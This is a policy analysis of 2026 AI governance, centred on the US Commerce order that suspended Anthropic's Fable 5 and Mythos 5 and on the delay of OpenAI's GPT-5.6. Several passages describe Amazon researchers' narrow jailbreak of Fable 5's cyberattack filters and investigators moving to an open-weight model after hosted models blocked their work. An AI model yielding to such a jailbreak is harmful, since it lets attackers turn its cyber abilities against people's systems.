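OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework for deciding when a model is safe enough to use or release. The frameworks differ, but broadly, each company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company has to put certain safeguards in place before going further.

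A company that writes its own framework can rewrite it. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is a reasonable argument for this, since one company's restraint achieves less if everyone can use a competitor's equally dangerous model. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

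Within the company, the board can overrule executives, and employees can object or resign. Outside it, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises a safety test and secretly skips it, but much less risk if it openly drops the test from its framework. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

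The federal government has been inconsistent about how hard it will press developers to report security incidents. In October its AI task force warned developers that they must report incidents or face unspecified consequences. A month later task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months, hoping that companies would report more, according to Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian newspaper relaying Bloomberg.

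### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It deals with models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Section 2, on defence, tells agencies to protect government networks and to help hospitals, small banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

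Section 3 sets up testing of models before release. It gives the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the government's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to design the scheme.

| Task | Who decides | Who is only consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the tests and the voluntary scheme | Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through its standards institute |
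| Determining which models the scheme covers | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others from the Department of War |
| Giving the government access | The developer | Nobody |
| Selecting early partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody |

The order gives the Commerce Department a say in the design but does not list it among those the NSA director must consult on coverage. It does not mention CAISI, Commerce's own testing centre. Commerce is nevertheless the department that can stop exports of a model.

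Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The wording is slightly unclear on whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as making the NSA the gatekeeper. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will be covered, and the public can't comment on them as it can on most federal standards. The firm adds that a foreign developer may face trouble in its own country for giving its model to an American intelligence agency.

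Under Section 3(b), a developer can choose to ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". For example, a developer planning to let banks use a model from 1 October could give government testers access from 1 September.

The order gives the testers at most 30 days but sets no deadline for them to answer the developer. It does not require the developer to wait for their findings or specify what should happen if they find something alarming. It also sets no minimum interval between release to partners and release to the public.

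The developer and the government are supposed to choose the partners together, but the order has no procedure for settling a disagreement. A bank with early access can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers get the same model, while a competing bank has to wait. Ropes & Gray warns that early access could create a privileged tier of companies.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could require export licences for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also gives developers no right to sue the government for failing to follow the order.

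The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, found in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The order provides no new money. It also brings sensitive details about models together in government systems, where hackers may look for them. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very useful for making biological weapons and still not be covered.

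The scheme may become less voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray expects that companies that stay out could face informal pressure once competitors join. The export controls on Anthropic's models probably add to that pressure, since a developer that refuses to cooperate now knows what else the government can do. But they weaken one reason for joining, because a developer that cooperates can't be sure of avoiding the same treatment. The White House still had not published the detailed framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

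### The American and British testing institutes

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results. The Trump administration kept the office but renamed it. CAISI has always needed the developer's agreement to see a model.

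In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In May CAISI announced testing arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down on instructions from the White House.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw the instruction as a move by Cairncross to gain control over testing, and complained that the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI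 Models* cites a July CAISI assessment of a Chinese model, so the halt may not have covered foreign models at first. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was answering informally to a White House office, relying on two former officials who would not give their names. In the version ABC News published, critics feared that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

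The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also has no power to refuse a release, but it is far better funded. The Associated Press puts CAISI's yearly allocation at $10 million, an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer counts some extra money from a government technology fund, bringing the American total to $15 million, and says that AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. That implies just under $90 million for AISI, reasonably close to the first estimate.

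AISI also seems to have more effect than CAISI on what developers do. Transformer looked at the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but outsiders can see the results of AISI's work.

AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. So a testing body can be close to the head of government and still be useful. The American arrangement is more worrying because it came with the removal of a director and the end of public reports, which makes it hard to tell whether the White House is listening to the testers or silencing them.

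Many new systems are agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and testing them is a hard scientific problem even for a well-funded institute. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests check only whether an agent completed its task. An agent asked to book a flight may book the correct one but make a serious mistake on the way. Testers need to examine every step, and there is no standard process for doing that.

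### Binding law in the European Union and the American states

Developers in the European Union do not need permission to release a general-purpose model, but they have legal duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

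A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, and generally to let outside experts evaluate their riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

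The EU's rules mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market, and the law exempts research and testing before then. A developer could therefore use a powerful model inside its laboratory for months without being subject to most of the rules.

California does more to regulate internal use. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

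Senate Bill 53 also gives companies' published frameworks some legal force. A large developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it violates the current version, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies. The European maximum for a company with €1 billion in revenue would be €30 million.

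New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law does not include that ban.

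Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety rules. Illinois has also banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy since August 2025. The ban restricts one use of a model, but its developer can still release it.

| Jurisdiction | Permission needed before release? | Disclosure | Outside audit |
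|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | No | Voluntary, to the government | None required |
| United Kingdom, AISI | No | Voluntary, to the institute | Testing by agreement |
| European Union | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Required, mainly to the Commission | The Commission can order an evaluation |
| California | No | Required, to the public and the state | None required |
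| New York, from 2027 | No | Required, to the public and the state | None required |
| Illinois, 2025 bill | No | Proposed, to the public | Proposed, every year |

Disclosure lets outsiders criticise a developer, but they may have only the developer's own account to go on. An auditor can check that account against internal records, but an audit is only as good as the rules it applies, so a company that promises very little can pass easily. Of the three, only a permit stops a release until someone approves it. A permit requires an agency that can reach a sound decision quickly, and none of these governments has created one for AI models in general.

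The future of the state laws is uncertain. According to Ropes & Gray, President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies will need to persuade a court or Congress to override one.

### What governments can do about open weights

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire explains that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of its effect on American employers. The developer of a hosted model can at least try to find out who its users are, but someone who posts weights on a public website cannot restrict them to Americans.

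Export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, and the Biden administration followed this practice when it first restricted exports of model weights. As *The Open Weight Paradox* describes, its diffusion rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. The exclusion had a practical basis, since a licence requirement can't undo copies that people have already made.

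*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A government can act before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. After publication, it can restrict the chips needed to run a large model or act against companies that host it. The BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips takes this approach. These measures work best against large services, because a small model may run on an ordinary home computer.

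Just Security opposes export controls on open models. The controls would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would end open access and probably slow American innovation. They would also do little about misuse inside the United States. This is a strong objection to controlling every open model, but it is weaker for a model that tests have shown to be exceptionally dangerous, since the harm from publishing it could outweigh the loss to other developers.

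American developers could also challenge a licence requirement as a restriction on free speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court might treat model weights differently, because they are numbers produced by training and nobody can read them as programmers read source code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly and go to court to block a film, and the court to rule promptly.

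In July 2026 some American policymakers also discussed measures that could amount to a ban on Chinese models. In mid-2026, according to National Law Review, these models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Many businesses like them because no government can switch off a copy that a business runs on its own machines.

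The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* questions how a ban would treat a Chinese model on an American company's own server, or one that an American start-up had substantially improved. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Dell signed a letter defending open models. They have a commercial interest, since they sell the equipment and services used to run these models, but the Hugging Face example shows that open models also help people defend against attacks.

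Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban on open models but opposes exempting them from safety rules. It would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as with closed models. The rule would have to apply before release, while the developer can still test the model and withhold the weights. American regulators would struggle to enforce it against a company in China.

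Foreign competition also limits how much time a government gains by restricting an American model. CAISI judged in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. In July it found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If those gaps persist, defenders may have six to eight months to prepare before an open model catches up with a restricted one. The estimates describe overall ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread earlier or later than that.

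China's government may itself restrict its developers' releases. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast. By October the government had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke thinks, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of models but isn't stopping it yet. Such controls could keep future versions of Alibaba's Qwen models inside China, but people had already downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times.

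## When a permission process has no clear owner

Within a month of signing Executive Order 14409, the US government had led Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, although the order did not create a licence for AI models. Neither company could look up which office had the final say, what that office wanted to see, or when it would answer.

### Five faults and how to test for them

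In some permission processes, nobody is responsible for deciding. The test is whether any office must accept a request and answer it. If an applicant can write to five offices and each can properly reply that the matter belongs to another, no office has that duty.

A permission process has no clear owner if no single body's approval is enough, even though several bodies may be able to refuse. For example, a Chinese company buying H200 chips needed the consent of two governments.

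The person who signs a decision may not have made it. Ministers often sign what others have drafted, which does no harm unless the applicant then has to persuade someone else too. An outsider can check for this by comparing the signature with the record of who negotiated, who supplied the evidence and who could change the result.

An agency may use a power that legislators created for another purpose. The test is whether the real reason for the decision meets the legal standard. A mismatch matters partly because a law's safeguards usually suit its original purpose.

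A process may also lack a deadline, stated reasons or an appeal. This is the easiest fault to check for, because the decision should include an end or review date, the facts it was based on, and the name of a body that can overturn it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*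 (2026).

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up on a White House call about something else, and officials told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, cites a person who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

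Bessent discussed the problem on Friday morning with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others. According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against this on three calls with officials. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had switched both models off by about 10 p.m.

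The order was an is-informed letter, the kind of letter BIS had used against NVIDIA's H20 chip. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Herrera and Nolan add that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The government published nothing about the order in the Federal Register, its official journal, according to National Law Review.

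Export law treats anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident as a foreign person. A French engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco therefore needed a licence to use the company's own model. Americans could still use it lawfully, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them, because a billing address shows where customers live but not their nationality. The company told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

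### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for the government's worry, since the models could reportedly help foreign intelligence services attack computer systems. But the law firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used a country-specific rule to require licences for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also contradicted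 BIS's advice on remote access from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which was still on its website.

For people inside the United States, the order depended on whether the exporter "released" controlled technology, because a deemed export requires a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

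Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone the program as a deemed export. Distillation is similar but harder, so it would be surprising if it made every answer from an AI model an export.

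The government's procedure adds to the doubt. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve is-informed letters. That may be right for the military-intelligence rule, but it leaves open whether the 2018 act required consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce controlled an emerging technology. Four House members had asked Lutnick about this on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

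Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, before Congress had its answers. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Because the 2018 act leaves little room for judicial review, the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably made a ruling less urgent.

### Who made the decision

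Lutnick signed the letter, but several other officials were reportedly involved. Cai and Haslett's sources say that Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick were on the calls with Amodei, and that Kessler and several White House aides joined some of them. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence in which Lutnick seems to have mattered less than Bessent, Wiles and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Most of this comes from anonymous sources.

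It is also unclear whose technical judgement the government relied on. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and credited "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said this work belonged to CAISI. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that the results had little influence. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the NSA had checked Amazon's findings. No agency has published an assessment that would settle the question.

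Reports differ even on the reason for the export limits on Anthropic. The usual explanation is the jailbreak, but *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation's access.

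Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company promptly cut off that customer when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

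To get the order lifted, Anthropic needed to know which problem to solve. It could fix a jailbreak by improving its filters, whereas a problem with Chinese access called for stricter customer checks. The letter gave no factual reason for the order, so the company had to work out the problem from telephone calls.

### The Pentagon's earlier designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, after talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American business. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

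Some observers saw the June order as part of this quarrel. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune (2026), and no public document shows one. The bad feeling still probably made the calls on 12 June harder. It also left the company dealing with government departments that had made separate decisions. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk, CAISI was testing its models under an agreement, and Commerce then restricted two of those models because they were so capable.

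### A last resort or a misunderstanding

The administration says it tried persuasion first. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark the Atlantic Council repeats, that officials had used export controls as a last resort and had first spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. Sacks gave much the same account under his own name, saying that Amodei had refused to act and that the government issued the order reluctantly. Another official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

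Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of behaviours. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that no developer could release a frontier model if a single one justified a recall.

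Both sides can be right about the hours of discussion. The letter came almost four and a half hours after the 1 p.m. call, which allowed for a long phone discussion but left very little time to investigate a security flaw.

Anthropic has the stronger technical case on the public evidence. It later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar point. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

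The administration has a better argument about Anthropic's conduct that Friday. Officials with a warning from a major cloud company could reasonably ask for a short pause while experts examined the warning, and a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic less than what followed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. But a company needs to know why it is being asked to pause, and the Anthropic source said that the 1 p.m. caller mentioned only a "national security threat".

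### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with the company, according to Transformer, while another White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, pushed a different set of demands. Fortune (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown to meet Lutnick and Amodei stepped back, which reduced the friction.

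On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, but the letter removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

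Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Cyber Security News (2026), his letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models in dispute, and to work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

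Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners.

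### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. In late June, two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The source for Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited security concerns. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

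OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners got access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving customers one by one. OpenAI's public announcement, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said the company had "shared" its partners' names with the government, which does not mean that it needed approval for each one. The memo is better evidence of how the arrangement worked, provided that the press reported it accurately.

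By 8 July the administration no longer objected to a wider release of GPT-5.6, but a White House official disputed that it had given OpenAI clearance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official's statement: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the companies alone decide when and how to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, though Fortune (2026) notes that he did not describe any.

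The White House official's remark was legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had shut Anthropic out of its foreign markets. Kessler connected the two in July, telling the House committee that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the result as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of export controls. OpenAI seems to have been uncomfortable with it, saying that government access of this kind should not become the "long-term default", according to DW.

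### A framework that few people could read

The executive order was supposed to replace this improvisation with a regular procedure. Before the Fable 5 order, Heath (2026) had already warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order gave officials broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it as of 13 October.

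In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), Conner writes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests both companies' models.

An unpublished framework may say who decides and by when. A developer with a copy may know exactly what to expect, while a start-up without a copy has to guess. Members of Congress and the public can't tell whether officials followed the procedure, because they don't know what it is.

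### The tests applied

In the table, "documented" means a claim rests on a letter, an official or company statement, or a named official's testimony. "Reported" means it rests on journalists' unnamed sources or on documents known only from press accounts.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Did any office have the job of deciding? | Documented: none before release. After 12 June, Commerce could grant licences or lift the order. | Documented: none. The White House denied that permission existed. |
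| Could several refuse and none approve? | Documented: Commerce could approve alone. Reported: it faced pressure from Treasury and the White House in both directions. | Documented: OpenAI held talks with Commerce and Treasury. Reported: two White House offices made the request. No office could give a binding yes. |
| Did the formal decider really decide? | Documented: Lutnick signed all three letters. Reported: others had at least as much influence. | Documented: OpenAI made the formal decision. Reported: officials approved its early customers. |
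| Did the government use a power made for another purpose? | Documented: it applied a military-intelligence rule to every foreign person. | Documented: it used no formal power. Kessler later mentioned export controls as a threat. |
| Were there a deadline, reasons and an appeal? | Documented: the order had no end date. Anthropic says it gave no specific reasons. Courts had only a limited role. | No public deadline or detailed reasons. OpenAI had no order to appeal. |

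The Fable 5 case had an identifiable decision-maker once the letter arrived. Its clearest faults were the use of a power that didn't fit the case and the lack of written reasons, and the evidence for both doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Several outlets report that officials other than Lutnick had influence, which is plausible, but the public record doesn't prove it.

The GPT-5.6 case did less damage but is a better example of a process with no clear owner. Anthropic's customer could challenge a letter in court, whereas OpenAI had received only a request that it was formally free to decline, so a judge would have had no order to cancel.

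### The anticommons

A process with many vetoes can be compared to what property theorists call an anticommons, a resource that people use too little because several owners can each exclude everyone else. The opposite problem arises in a commons, such as an open pasture, where nobody can exclude anyone else and people overuse it. Michael Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, gave the example of Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell, lease, occupy and profit from each shop, so a trader who wanted to use one needed a deal with all of them.

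James Buchanan and Yong Yoon (2000) modeled the idea mathematically in *Symmetric Tragedies*. In their model, n holders each set their own charge for using a resource, and a user has to pay them all. Demand is 1 minus the total price, so everyone who might want the resource uses it when it is free, and nobody does when the total price reaches 1.

Call the total price P. A holder charging p earns p × (1 − P). A higher charge brings in more from each remaining user but drives some users away, and the holder earns most when p = 1 − P. All n holders make the same calculation, so:

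P = n × (1 − P), which gives P = n/(n + 1)

With n holders, use is what remains, 1/(n + 1). A single holder charges one half, and use falls to one half. Four holders charge one fifth each, for a total of four fifths, and use falls to one fifth. The four together also earn less than the single holder would, 0.16 compared with 0.25, because each ignores that its charge drives away the other three holders' customers as well as its own.

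In a permit process, the equivalent of a charge might be a month's delay, a stack of documents or a change to the product. Four government offices took part in the reported GPT-5.6 discussions, and each could have asked for a little more testing without considering what the others had already requested. The analogy shows how reasonable demands can add up to an unreasonable one, but its fractions do not apply to permits.

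Officials do not profit from the delay they cause, so they have no reason to maximise it. They may still ask for too much, because people blame them for a disaster and rarely thank them for an approval. Delays also do not always add up as prices do. Four 30-day reviews take 120 days if they run one after another, but only 30 if they run at the same time.

Many permits are also either granted or refused. If four independent reviewers each approve nine applications in ten, about 66 in 100 will get all four approvals. Officials within one government usually have a common superior who can tell them to agree, but Heller's Moscow traders and the buyers of H200 chips had no such person to turn to.

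The most fundamental difference is what counts as a loss. In the simple model, every unused parking space or empty shop is waste. But permits exist because some uses harm other people, so if a reviewer keeps a dangerous AI model off the market, the lower use is the intended benefit.

### Too many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is also difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

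To assign responsibility, Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed and whether that official had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He found two common approaches inadequate. One holds the person at the top responsible, whatever that person knew or could control. The other blames the whole organisation, which tends to mean that no individual is held responsible.

Blaming the person at the top for the Fable 5 order, whether Lutnick or the president, would give Congress someone to question. But if the NSA checked Amazon's findings badly, its analysts should answer for their advice, and if Bessent pushed for the order against Lutnick's judgement, he should answer for that. In its 18 June letter, Congress asked for much of this information, including who had prepared the technical evaluations and who would decide whether to restore access.

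In his testimony, Kessler defended the decision as the government's own evaluation, then said evaluation was CAISI's job. Within Commerce, the official who signed the decision therefore relied on an assessment by people who had little influence on that decision, and neither side fully answered for the judgement that Fable 5 was too dangerous to export.

An anticommons and a problem of many hands need not occur together. Lutnick could lift the June order alone, so it was not legally an anticommons, but it still had the problem of many hands. Conversely, if three agencies each held a veto and published signed reasons for using it, the project would be slow, but it would be clear who had delayed it.

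### What customers, foreign users and developers paid

Overnight, customers lost a product that some had already built into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call either model, including indirectly through another supplier. Companies also had to consider their employees' nationality, because they could unknowingly break export rules if a program automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the damage, but a business that switched still had to check that the replacement worked.

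Some organisations outside the United States had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they remained cut off when American organisations regained access on 26 June. National Law Review reports that President Macron of France complained at the G7 summit that the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next". He thought this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. Foreign businesses now have one more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models.

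Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of $965 billion when it lost its two newest products. It has not said how much revenue it lost. OpenAI's general release came 13 days after its limited one. For other developers, the main problem was uncertainty. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in an industry that had backed President Trump for his light touch on regulation now wished for rules like President Biden's.

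The episode may also discourage people from reporting security problems. Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak, as a responsible researcher should, and within days the dispute had shut down a product. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched". A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may now hesitate to tell an official. But Anthropic responded by setting up a round-the-clock team and a public programme to receive such reports, so researchers who go to the developer should now get a faster answer.

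### The argument for acting informally

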